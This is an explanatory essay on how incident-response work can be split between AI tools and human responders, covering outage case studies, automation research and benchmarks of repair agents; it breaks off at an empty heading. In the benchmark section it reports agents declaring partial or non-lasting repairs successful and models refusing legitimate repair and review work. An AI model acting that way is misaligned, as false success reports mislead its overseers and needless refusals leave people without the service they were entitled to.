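# Dividing incident work between AI tools and human responders under time pressure

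## Incident response and the trade-off between speed and thoroughness

An incident is an unplanned event that is doing harm, or soon will, and that people must understand and contain quickly. Examples include a website that stops loading, an intruder in a company's network and a patient deteriorating on a ward. Responders are the people who diagnose, contain or coordinate an incident, such as on-call engineers, security analysts and nurses. Many of them now have AI tools, meaning software that uses machine learning, including language models, to filter, summarise, diagnose, recommend or act. Simpler scripts, such as a rule that adds servers when load rises, are automation. Anyone who brings an AI tool into incident work must decide which parts of the work it takes over and which stay with people. The answer depends on time pressure, which long predates AI tools and rarely lets responders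 be as careful as they would like.

In *Dear researchers* (2026), an appeal to academics, software reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein explains that incident response differs from ordinary repair. Someone debugging a program wants to find the source of the fault and fix it permanently, while a responder wants the system healthy again as soon as possible. A responder will undo a recent change on much weaker evidence than someone debugging would accept. Undoing the change is a mitigation, an action that stops or reduces the harm whether or not anyone knows the cause.

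### One outage, from first alert to review

In April 2026 the social network Bluesky went down on and off for about eight hours for roughly half its users. Calabro (2026), the engineer who worked on the outage, describes it in *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem*.

An alert reached the team on Saturday 4 April and deserved a look at triage, the step where responders sort alerts by urgency and decide which to close and which to pass on. Calabro suspected the network links to outside providers, but he checked the monitoring and found nothing wrong there. He did notice bursts of errors from the servers that fetch posts. These servers keep recently used data in a cache, a fast temporary store that reduces the load on the main database. They had run out of ports, the numbered endpoints that a computer needs for new connections. The bursts coincided with the drops in traffic. He therefore knew early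 on what was failing but not why, because every kind of cache request was failing in the same way and the metrics did not separate one client program from another.

Calabro spent most of the weekend searching for the cause while the service ran in a degraded state. On Monday it crashed. Every failed cache request wrote a line to the log, at a rate of millions of attempts a second. The writing tied up the servers, memory ran out, and after each restart the old connections still held ports that the new process needed. The service would run for about half an hour, crash and restart. After seeing substantial packet loss in network traces, Calabro also posted a public notice that blamed an outside provider, but the packet loss, though real, was not the cause.

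The team ended the outage on Monday with a workaround, a few lines of code that gave each cache connection a random local address and so greatly increased the number of available ports. Calabro calls the fix "insane" and "effective". The team found the cause on Wednesday. A new internal program, launched the week before, sent fewer than three requests a second, but some were for 15,000 to 20,000 posts at once, compared with the typical one to fifty. The code that served them was the only part of that system without a limit on simultaneous work. By Friday Calabro had published the review, whose main recommendation is to collect metrics on each client.

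A larger response would usually also have an incident commander, who coordinates the other responders and decides priorities. A familiar fault might have a runbook, a set of written steps for handling a known kind of incident.

Calabro mentions no AI tool, but one could have listed every recent launch, including the new program, within a minute or two. It could also have given the packet loss as its diagnosis, in equally fluent prose. Hochstein, who discusses the same outage, describes the output of AI diagnosis tools as "yet another signal" for responders to weigh. The output is sometimes right and sometimes far off, and responders can't easily tell which from the output alone.

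People who rely on such a signal too readily show automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking. Acting on a tool's wrong output is a commission error. Amazon described one in March 2026, after the Financial Times linked a series of its outages to AI-assisted changes. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Missing a problem because the tool did not flag it is an omission error. Suppose Bluesky had relied on a tool that ranked client programs by number of requests. The client program responsible made fewer than three requests a second, so it would have been near the bottom of the list, and a team that read only the top would have missed it.

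### What people trade, and why it looks wrong afterwards

In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Erik Hollnagel, a founder of the safety field called resilience engineering, named the responder's predicament the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO). People cannot use the same time and effort both to prepare an action and to carry it out. They favour thoroughness when safety and quality matter most, and efficiency when output does. Nobody can maximise both at once, and an activity fails without a minimum of each. Bluesky's response on Monday fits this description closely. If the team had waited until it was certain of the cause, the outage could have lasted until Wednesday, but without any diagnosis it would not have known that it was short of ports.

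The idea also applies outside software. *ETTO's* (2009), Patient Safety Solutions' review of the book for hospital readers, notes that the reviewers already taught the idea as part of analysing the causes of medical accidents.

Trading thoroughness for speed usually works. Systems tend to behave as they did last week, so a responder who acts on resemblance to an earlier case is usually right and saves the hours a full search would take. Hollnagel therefore argues that successes and failures both come from people adjusting their work to their circumstances, contrary to the common assumption that they have different origins. Vinson (2006), in *Failures and ETTO*, a note on an earlier essay by Hollnagel, applies this to systems, where no single component explains either normal performance or failure. A manager who bans a shortcut after an accident therefore also prevents responders from using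 it when it would restore service quickly.

Such a choice looks like an error only once somebody knows the outcome. In *Burned by 'let it burn'*, on his blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein describes a small wildfire that grew out of control after the US Forest Service decided to monitor it instead of putting it out. Had the agency spent scarce crews on that fire while another one escaped elsewhere, the press would have been just as harsh. Calabro's notice about the provider is a smaller example. If the provider had been at fault, the notice would have counted as prompt and accurate communication. David Woods, a researcher on cognitive work at Ohio State University, gives another reason in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002): practitioners work around the complexities of their systems so well that later reviewers do not see those complexities and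 attribute the failure to human error.

According to Hollnagel, a machine trades off speed against thoroughness only where its designers build that in, and then by a fixed rule. In an incident tool, the rule consists of settings such as how long the tool searches or how close a match must be before it raises an alert. Whoever chooses those settings makes the trade-off in advance for every incident, without having seen any of them.

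### How engineers make the trade during an outage

In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Allspaw (2015) reconstructed one outage at the online marketplace Etsy to find out which rules of thumb engineers use. Shortly after 1:00 p.m. on 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season, a generic list of trending items replaced the personalised homepage. Twelve minutes after the first reports, someone noticed that the request that filled the homepage sidebar had slowed sharply. By 1:32 the engineers had traced the errors to a single closed shop, and four minutes later they found that a post on the company blog linked to it. Errors for the missing shop bypassed the cache, so every page load triggered a full request. Staff took the post down, and the sidebar was back by 2:15 with its blog section switched off.

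Allspaw collected the eight engineers' chat transcripts, logs of the graphs they had opened, the times of code changes and the alerts, and then interviewed the engineers with cues to prompt their memory. He coded this material into a timeline of coordination, diagnosis and what he calls disturbance management, the work of limiting the damage. Nearly everything the engineers did was meant to stabilise the site, and full recovery could wait. In about an hour they shared five hypotheses, and after each one somebody looked for evidence for or against it.

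The engineers used four shortcuts. They first looked for a link with the latest software change. If they found none, they widened the search to anything that might contribute. They pursued the explanation that came to mind most easily, because the symptoms resembled either a recent event or an old one that had been hard to diagnose. When they changed code, they relied on a colleague's review more than on automated tests, and twice they pushed a change before the tests had finished. This last shortcut shows that engineers can trade thoroughness for speed within a single step, since they still checked their changes but used a quicker method.

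One outage that ended well cannot show how often these shortcuts mislead responders. Research on anomaly response, the study of how people deal with unexpected system behaviour, describes a messier process. The basic pattern, which Allspaw takes from Woods, is a loop in which responders act on their best current explanation, watch what happens, and revise the diagnosis if the result surprises them. Each action therefore also tests the explanation behind it. Researchers who used chat logs to reconstruct several outages at web companies found the same loop, but with much more disorder. In one case, slow responses spread across search, cache and website before dawn. Half an hour in, some engineers blamed the cache while others suspected the network. A network engineer with better metrics ruled out the cache. About an hour in, somebody remembered that the team had rerouted its database backups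 between two data centres earlier that week. The backups ran weekly, so the change had done no harm until that night.

In these cases, responders prioritized recent changes, even when the evidence may have pointed elsewhere. They committed to actions while still unsure and kept generating hypotheses afterwards. Discarded hypotheses often helped them develop one that survived. Teams can switch between hypotheses too quickly to explore any in depth, which psychologists call thematic vagabonding, or they can fixate on one and ignore the signals against it. In *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), Hochstein argues that language-model agents fixate too, and he expects no single agent to escape the problem. For both people and software, he recommends a second perspective, sometimes just a colleague who asks how anyone knows that the problem is not something else.

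An AI tool can provide that second perspective, but it can also fix the whole team on one wrong idea. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, uses the company's language model, Claude, to help with outages of Claude itself. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he describes a mistake it keeps making. When the service loses a cache of intermediate results, the servers have to redo a lot of work, and the graph shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Claude always concludes that demand has risen and recommends adding servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times, and he thinks a newcomer to the team would believe it at once.

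### The proposal: speed from the tool, thoroughness from people

In the conference talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed, who manages incident operations at the company Chime, applies Hollnagel's principle to dividing work between AI and people. He suggests that people let AI be the "efficiency arm" of the scale and "use the extra time to become more thorough". Each still faces the trade-off between speed and thoroughness, but together they can do what neither can alone, provided that the time AI saves is actually available to the human responders.

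If AI tools pull the logs during an incident, a responder could use the time to test a rival explanation or ask what a mitigation might break. Between incidents, a team with fewer chores could study its system and prevent the next failure. Reed's wording suggests he is thinking more of the time between incidents, since he wants people to have the capability ready for when thoroughness counts. He is wary of responders turning to AI first during an incident, because he sees the incident as the result of a failed bet on efficiency and thinks a responder whose first thought is that AI will solve it is making the same bet again.

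There is better evidence that tools can save time in diagnosis than that engineers will use the saved time for more careful repairs. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes an outage that the firm's on-call engineers and its AI tool investigated in parallel. The tool identified the cause in 8 minutes and the engineers in 28. This is a seller's account of one favourable case. The tool also ran in the background, so the engineers did not gain those 20 minutes, and the comparison does not show whether they would have used them for a more careful repair.

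An AI tool can also sometimes be both fast and thorough. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude traced them to requests with exactly 22 images, then to some 200 accounts that were all sending such requests, and then to about 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them dormant. The errors were a by-product of fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug and stopped. Claude searched more thoroughly because extra queries took almost no effort. In the lost-cache outages, however, the same model gathered evidence quickly but misread it. A tool that collects evidence thoroughly may not judge it thoroughly, so Reed's plan is most convincing if people still do the judging.

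### Two objections

Hochstein objects that checking the tool is also work, so the same principle applies to it. *Caveat promptor*, another post on Surfing Complexity, follows a software team that adopts AI agents to write code. The output always looks plausible but is not always correct, so someone must review it. Reviewing code one did not write is hard, and gets harder as the changes grow. If the review takes as long as writing the code would have, the team gains nothing, so it is under steady pressure to shorten the review. The reviewers are sceptical at first, but later they learn where mistakes tend to be and look mainly there, which is sensible and usually works. Eventually a mistake somewhere else contributes to an incident, and a manager reminds everyone to review carefully. Hochstein expects the reminder to have no effect, because the incentives that shortened the review are still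 in place.

He is writing about programming on an ordinary working day, and the pressure to skip the check is greater during an incident. Reed reports a case in which responders asked an AI tool to translate a small piece of code into another programming language. They used the tool because they did not know that language, so they could hardly review the result. The new code had no tests, since nobody had asked for any, and it caused a further incident. Reed guesses, though he admits he cannot prove it, that the episode made the original incident two to three times as long. Even a careful review can miss a fault. The outage at Grafana Labs began with a database query that an AI tool had written and that had passed both automated checks and what the write-up's author calls a thorough review.

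Hochstein's argument is much stronger against handing diagnosis to AI tools than against handing them search. A responder can quickly confirm a quoted log line by opening the log. Confirming a claim about why the line appeared may take an hour, so responders will skip that check.

Woods's objection concerns the organisation, and would hold even if every responder checked every output. Under his law of stretched systems, every system "is stretched to operate at its capacity", and people exploit any improvement as soon as it arrives to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". Woods cites a 1996 review of military technology by Cordesman and Wagner. Designers had meant much of the equipment to ease the operator's burden, but almost without exception commanders used it to demand more from the operator. By this law, Reed's plan would save minutes, but the responder would not get them, because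 the company would ship more changes or give the same people more services to look after.

There are signs of this in software already. Reed says that so far "AI's main impact on my life is more incidents", because his colleagues produce more code. Palcuie hopes that language models will take over routine mitigations and free people for prevention, but worries that cheaper software will mean more of it, in more complicated systems that break in more interesting ways. In *Life comes at you fast*, also on Surfing Complexity, Hochstein observes that AI coding may have raised productivity without a similar gain in reliability so far. Google's *AI in SRE* already allocates the time that its reliability engineers stand to gain. They are to define guardrails, curate evaluation data and govern the agents. That may well be the right use of the time, but this new work leaves little of it as slack for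 the next outage.

Still, the law is a generalisation from field observations, and it gives no rate. It describes what to expect of an organisation that makes no deliberate effort to protect the saved time, but it does not show that such an effort must fail.

### What would settle the dispute

Reed, Hochstein and Woods could all accept that a good tool shortens diagnosis, but they disagree about what happens to the time saved, so measuring speed will not settle the question.

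To test Hochstein's objection, an experimenter can plant known wrong outputs among the right ones and record the catch rate, the share of a tool's wrong outputs that the people checking it stop in time. The experimenter can compare the catch rate on a calm shift and on one under time pressure, then test the same responders again after some months of mostly correct output. If the plan works, the catch rate stays steady, and teams with the tool test more rival explanations than teams without it. If Hochstein is right, responders spend less time on each check as they come to trust the tool, they catch a smaller share of unfamiliar mistakes, and reminding them to be careful changes neither.

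The evidence for or against Woods's law would come from staffing and workload records covering a year or more, both from teams that adopted a tool and from comparable teams that did not. The useful records are services and alerts per responder, changes shipped per week, people on the rota, and hours spent on reviews and prevention. The law has held if the tool cuts investigation time by a third, but prevention hours stay the same and each engineer covers more services. A team could pass Hochstein's test and fail this one, for instance if it checks every output conscientiously until management halves the rota.

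Data of either kind is scarce. Most of the cases above are practitioners' own accounts, and Grafana has a product to sell. Hochstein doubts that vendors or in-house pilot projects will ever provide better data, so he asks academic researchers for detailed case studies of real incidents.

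## Listing the tasks in an incident and assigning each one

Reed proposes relying on the tool for speed and on people for thoroughness. A team can only assign tasks, not qualities like these, so it first has to list the tasks. The list needs some detail, because a label such as "diagnosis" covers both work that a tool does well and work it does badly.

### The seven tasks

Responders have to detect the problem, gather evidence, form hypotheses about the cause, choose an action, carry it out, inform other people and record what happened. The Bluesky outage involved all seven, from the first alert to Friday's review.

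The tasks rarely happen in a fixed order, because responders revise their diagnosis as they act and may go from evidence to action several times within an hour. An assignment also has to work in later rounds, after the obvious explanation has failed.

Each task also splits into smaller ones. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of a university's security operations centre, the team that watches its networks for attacks. Gathering evidence on one alert could take four lookups, each dependent on the one before. An analyst checked the reputation of an outside address, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine's temporary network address to a device, and then found the device's owner. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system to the next, and only a small fraction of the time deciding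 whether the alert showed a real intrusion. A team that listed only "investigate the alert" could not see that the lookups and the decision might be assigned to different people or tools.

It also helps to treat generating options and selecting one as separate tasks. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people worked on a simulated control task. Endsley and Kaber divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it, and each function could go to the person, the computer or both. In an outage, a tool can likewise suggest five possible causes and leave the choice to a person.

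The list is detailed enough when every task on it produces something a colleague could check, such as a log extract, a list of possible causes or a completed command.

### Three approaches to assignment

The oldest approach gives each task to the person or machine that does it better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with machines. It rated people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant fact at the right moment, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. It rated machines better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, short-term storage, calculation and doing many things at once. In an incident, a machine would therefore watch the error rate and copy the logs, and an engineer would interpret both.

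Fitts's list is still a reasonable first draft, but its entries are dated. Language models can recognise patterns and improvise, sometimes very well. When Palcuie used Claude, it traced a rise in errors to thousands of fraudulent accounts, but it also repeatedly misread the graph of a lost cache. Knowing who is generally better at recognising patterns is therefore not enough to decide who should diagnose the next outage. The list also assigns each task entirely to a human or entirely to a machine.

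Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced that single choice with a separate level of automation for each of four stages: acquiring and filtering information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. At a low level of action selection, for example, the computer offers a person several options. At a higher level it acts unless the person vetoes the choice, and at the highest it acts alone. In a hospital, software could call attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. The levels are largely independent, so software could make the diagnosis alone and a doctor could then choose the treatment unaided.

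Five of the seven incident tasks fit this scheme. Detecting the incident and gathering evidence belong to acquisition, forming hypotheses to analysis, and choosing and carrying out an action to the last two stages. Informing and recording have no obvious place, which is awkward because practitioners use language models heavily for both. The appropriate type and level of automation can also change during an incident. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected harms to designers fixing both in advance. For instance, a team might want a tool to recommend actions when one service fails, but not when the monitoring that feeds the tool has failed too.

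Sidney Dekker and David Woods reject the assumption behind both approaches. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), named after the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at", they argue that designers treat automation as substitution, as if a machine could take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In practice, the handover creates new work because somebody has to give the machine what it needs, watch it, interpret its output and step in when it goes wrong. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how people and machines can work together, and they want machines whose activity people can see and redirect.

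Their objection means that a list of tasks and owners is incomplete until it includes the work that each handover adds. That work may be much smaller than the work it replaces, so a handover may still be worthwhile. The team also still has to decide who does each task, such as pulling the logs.

### What happens when automation fails

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to find out how more automation affects performance. Each experiment compared at least two versions of a system. The researchers counted a version as more automated if it worked at a higher level within a stage, or if it extended to later stages. They ranked the versions by degree of automation and used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely the ranking matched each outcome.

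When the automation worked, performance rose with the degree of automation (tau 0.51). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand again, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34) and had a poorer grasp of what the system was doing (−0.29). The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Reported workload tended to fall with more automation, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

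Automation was most likely to do harm when it went from analysing information to selecting an action. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017) concludes from the meta-analysis that automating only the gathering and analysis of information typically improves routine performance without making failures worse. On that reading, an AI tool could safely diagnose an outage as long as people chose the response.

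The evidence is too thin to support this rule. Only about half of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and their results conflicted. One found that every step up in automation made recovery worse, while another found no relation. Rankings also show how consistently an outcome changes, but not by how much. In a reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technological systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, and that the mix of experiments does not support applying their results to complex work. An outage that spreads across search, cache and website is the kind of unpredictable behaviour they mean.

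The definition of failure matters most for AI tools. In the meta-analysis, failure meant that the automation stopped and people knew they had to take over. A language model that gives a wrong diagnosis keeps running, and the responder may not know it has failed. The experiments therefore give a team some reason to keep the choice of action with people, but little assurance that it can hand diagnosis to an AI tool.

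### What security analysts hand over

There is little field evidence on language models in incident work, and most of it comes from security operations. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) graded 87 studies of AI for handling security alerts and found that only a small share had field evidence.

One exception is a study of eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks around the clock. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 of its analysts sent to the language model GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts volunteered and could use the model for any work task. Three researchers coded each query by task, subject and phrasing, with good agreement. In 31% of queries, analysts wanted to understand, analyse or write a command,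 and they typically asked what a command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned code and search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

The researchers conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, repeats that conclusion in its account, *AI cybersecurity study*. The set-up suggests another explanation. The model had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so they had little reason to ask it for a verdict on a case. Its explanations also often pointed out suspicious behaviour in a command, so analysts could get something close to a verdict without asking for one.

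Use was also very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were in the low-use group. The study covers a single centre and did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether analysts worked faster, so it shows which tasks they chose to hand over but not whether they chose well. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience.

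Practitioners elsewhere divide the work similarly. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations and had used language models. Each proposed uses for the models, rated their impact and feasibility, sketched an ideal workflow and then argued against it. Of the 15 uses that emerged, participants rated incident reports and summaries of threat information as both valuable and feasible. They considered incident analysis valuable but not yet feasible, mainly because the models lacked local knowledge. One manager's model kept flagging regular backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

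Security staff disagreed about letting a model act. One analyst thought automated actions were too risky. Another thought delay was worse, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to one kind of alert, which fires when the same account logs in from two distant places too quickly for anyone to have traveled between them. The argument depends on whether someone can undo the action, which a list of human and machine strengths leaves out.

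These are opinions from volunteers, most of them in Western Europe, and the models changed considerably over the 16 months of interviews. A larger but less controlled source suggests the same. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts written on Reddit security forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Nobody could verify who the posters were, but they mostly described language models as decision support. They less often described models that triage alerts under human supervision, and rarely models with full control of a response.

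Banstola and colleagues could compare what a tool offered with what analysts accepted. During a 14-month study, two of the researchers worked as analysts in the university centre and built an AI companion for it. The companion ran on local language models. It looked up evidence in the centre's systems, which it could read but not change, and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

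| Part of the companion's draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Evidence and analysis, in whole or in part | 98 (91%) |
| Recommendation | 74 (69%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |

On the other 34 tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action but usually kept nearly all of the text above it. Local knowledge explains many of the changed verdicts. The companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one detection rule for a type of network tunnel that is unusual in general but normal on a campus where students run their own devices.

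The analysts often lowered the companion's verdict but raised it only twice. They agreed with it on all 38 tickets where it called the alert harmless. It may have been right each time, but no independent expert rechecked the tickets, so it is unknown whether any were real attacks. Analysts did catch one invented web address, when someone asked the companion for its source. The study does not show how many other inventions went unquestioned.

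The study does show in some detail the new work that Dekker and Woods describe. Analysts added their own screenshots on 51 tickets, and on 12 they filled in a device, user or other detail that the companion had not found. They also wrote their own standing instructions for the companion and used them on 55 tickets. Even so, the three main users said that it saved them time. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 15 minutes by hand. Another took 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimated 10 to 20. The third took 20.6 minutes, which was within that analyst's estimate for a complex ticket but well above the estimate for a routine one. The researchers put the saving at 30 to 50%, but the comparison relies on remembered times, and analysts chose which tickets to give the companion. One analyst said that the saved time went into analysing tickets in more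 depth, as Reed hopes, but a single remark is weak support for his plan.

The meta-analysis draws the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action, which might permit a tool to give the verdict. Analysts in these studies hand over less. They readily accept evidence and explanation from a tool, but they treat the verdict as their own to make. Their boundary is safer for current AI tools, because the diagnosis a team believes often determines the action it takes, even when that diagnosis is wrong.

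### The first hour of an outage

Suppose payments start failing at an online shop at 14:00, twenty minutes after a software release. An incident commander and two engineers respond. Their AI tool can read logs, graphs and the record of recent changes but cannot change anything. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Minutes | Task | Owner | Reason | Checking work the handover creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
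| 0–3 | Detect the failure | Automation | A fixed threshold works the same way every time | An engineer confirms from a second source that customers cannot pay |
| 3–8 | Gather logs, graphs and recent changes | AI tool | There are many lookups, and each result is easy to verify | An engineer opens the source of every item the team will rely on and asks which systems the tool did not search |
| 5–15 | Form hypotheses | Engineers, then AI tool | The engineers know the local system, and the tool may suggest something they missed | An engineer looks for one observation that would rule out each of the tool's suggestions |
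| 15–20 | Choose to undo the release | Incident commander | The choice depends on business harm and on whether the team can reverse it | None, because the task stays with a person |
| 20–25 | Undo the release | Automation, started by an engineer | A tested script does not skip steps | The engineer confirms the target and version first, then watches whether payments recover |
| 10, 30, 50 | Inform staff and customers | AI tool drafts, incident commander sends | Drafting is routine, but a false statement does harm | The commander compares each claim with confirmed findings and deletes guesses about the cause |
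| 0–60 | Record events | AI tool | People stop taking notes when they are busy | An engineer corrects the timeline after payments recover |

The engineers write down their own hypotheses before they read the tool's, so that the whole team does not fixate on one fluent but wrong answer. In this incident, the commander decides whether to undo the release, because the release also fixed a security hole and the tool may not have that information. Whether a tool should ever undo a release without approval is a separate decision.

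The checks in the last column need owners too. Most of them fall in the first 25 minutes, when the engineers are busiest. With two engineers, one can check while the other investigates. With only one on call, the team should drop any handover that person has no time to check, starting with the tool's hypotheses. The checker also has to know the work. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees argued that only experts reliably spot a model's errors, so a newcomer is a poor choice, even if convenient.

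A rough calculation shows which tasks are faster to hand to a tool. The expected time with a tool is the time it runs, plus the time to check its output, plus the expected time lost to its errors. The team loses time if the checker catches an error and somebody has to do the task by hand, or if nobody catches it and the team follows a false lead. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume that a missed error loses the team an hour in both examples.

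| | Gathering evidence | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 10 min | 25 min |
| Tool's running time | 1 min | 5 min |
| Checking time | 2 min | 15 min |
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 5% | 30% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| Expected cost of caught errors | 0.4 min | 3.75 min |
| Expected cost of missed errors | 0.6 min | 9 min |
| **Expected time with the tool** | **4 min** | **about 33 min** |

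With these figures, the team gains six minutes by handing over the evidence and loses about eight by handing over the diagnosis. The calculation favors the engineers by assuming that they never make mistakes when working by hand, though Calabro's notice about the provider shows that they do. It also assumes that they wait for the tool. If they investigate while it runs, as in the first table, they lose only the time spent ruling out a poor suggestion.

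The diagnosis would be worth handing over if the check took less than about seven minutes and still caught half of the errors. A team can therefore gain as much from a quicker check as from a better tool. Banstola and colleagues saw something like this when their companion began attaching screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Analysts used it on three tickets in the first four weeks, when it reported its lookups only as text, and on 105 in the following two months, although the lookups had not changed.

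## Checking what current AI tools can do on their own

The error rates in the payments example are invented, and a team repeating the calculation needs real ones. With the other figures unchanged, handing over the diagnosis would save time only if the tool were wrong in fewer than about 12% of cases, compared with the 30% in the example. Software operations is the best place to look for real error rates, because engineers can break a copy of a system on purpose, ask a tool to fix it and watch the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests with a fixed scoring rule.

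A benchmark's scoring rule matters as much as the score. Most of these benchmarks test agents, AI tools that choose and carry out a series of steps by themselves, and an agent's final report can be a poor guide to what it did. In *Executable Ground Truth*, C and Yashwanth let agents edit the faulty source file, then ran a program that reproduces the original failure. Three models that reason before answering fixed all five incidents, while three without that feature fixed one each, mostly because they never finished. A grader who scored only reports would not have seen this. A repair that passes such a check once may still fail under load or after a restart, so *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for infrastructure work, includes later checks.

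### Naming the cause

The simplest benchmarks test only diagnosis. In May 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published tests built with IBM in which agents read logs, trace dependencies and name the component at fault. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%, and stronger models have come out since.

ORCA-bench, which Gong, Choi and colleagues released in July 2026, is meant to show how ready agents are for on-call work. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 1,079 tasks on recorded monitoring data. An agent succeeds if it detects that something is wrong and identifies the cause or causes. The tasks vary in how specific the initial report is, how early the agent is called and whether other faults are present. The agent changes nothing, so it cannot do damage, and the score includes no penalty for damage.

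The most useful part of ORCA-bench for an on-call team is its 195 control tasks, in which nothing is wrong. Engineers get woken for false alarms, and a tool that always names a cause will send them looking for a fault that does not exist. Fu and colleagues report that the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. A benchmark containing only real faults could measure how often that model misses a cause, but not how it responds when nothing is wrong.

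An AI tool that diagnoses incidents well may still be bad at repairing them. Fu and colleagues cite R2Act, a study of failures in online services, in which models proposed an invalid recovery action for 39.5 to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. A team that wants a tool to make repairs therefore needs evidence from tests in which the tool makes repairs.

### Repairing a running system

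Fu and colleagues built Incident-Arena to supply that evidence. It has 20 tasks on three applications: an online shop, a business administration system and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. Thirteen of the tasks use the chat service. Each task starts a complete copy of the application with simulated users and one or more planted faults, such as a limit on database connections that is too low. The agent has an hour and can read metrics and logs, but it can change only what the task permits.

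When the agent finishes, the testers keep the traffic running for three minutes and measure errors, response times and the share of requests that succeed. They also restart the affected service or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and check that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data and safeguards intact. An attempt passes only if it meets all of these conditions, so an agent that repairs the fault but causes new damage that these checks detect still fails. For example, emptying a queue might silence an alert, but the attempt would fail because the work in the queue would be lost.

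The researchers ran ten models three times on each task at every available reasoning setting, for 3,000 attempts in all. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a top score that the paper gives as 64.3% in its abstract, 65% in its conclusion and 60% in a chart of results by task. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Astra passed 59% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 54% and the weakest model 26%. With only 20 tasks, the 95% interval for Astra runs from 43% to 74%, so its lead over Opus 5.5 may be due to chance. Higher reasoning settings helped little. Among the eight models with five settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

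Some attempts failed because the model refused to work. AI companies train their models to decline requests that look like hacking, and repairing a broken server can look like that. Fu and colleagues retried each refusal up to three times before counting it as a failure. They do not report how many attempts ended this way, so readers cannot separate refusal from inability in the scores. The number may not be small, since when they later asked four models to review the transcripts for cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 696 of the 3,000, though Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for responders because the service stays down either way. A team should still record refusals separately, because it may be able to avoid them by changing supplier or getting approved access.

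The agents usually found the right action quickly, with a median of 3.3 minutes to the first correct step. Their main problem was stopping at the right time. The agent took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% of those attempts passed. About half of the rest failed because the agent stopped before the service had recovered. A backlog was still draining, or duplicate records left by the fault remained. Most of the others failed a safety check, sometimes because the agent kept adjusting a setting it had already corrected.

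Agents had particular trouble with faults that had several causes. On those tasks, they made only part of the repair in 595 attempts, and in 549 of these they declared the job complete. Two tasks that combined a strict consistency setting with too few database connections had pass rates of 10%. Agents failed the hardest task, a fault in the component that puts chat messages in order, in 148 of 150 attempts. The models also differed in which faults they could fix. Opus 5.5 fixed one three-cause slowdown in 13 of 15 attempts and Astra never did, while Astra always fixed a failure to save new records that Opus 5.5 never fixed. The model with the best average may therefore not be the best one for a particular team's incidents.

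A separate experiment shows why responders should not rely on the agent's report of success. Fu and colleagues set up a database fault that came back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test succeeded between two recurrences. An engineer who checked for recovery on the team's own graphs a few minutes later would have caught all 11 false reports.

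Human scores on comparable work are rare. Fu and colleagues cite one from DBA-Bench, a database benchmark in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

### Many faults at once

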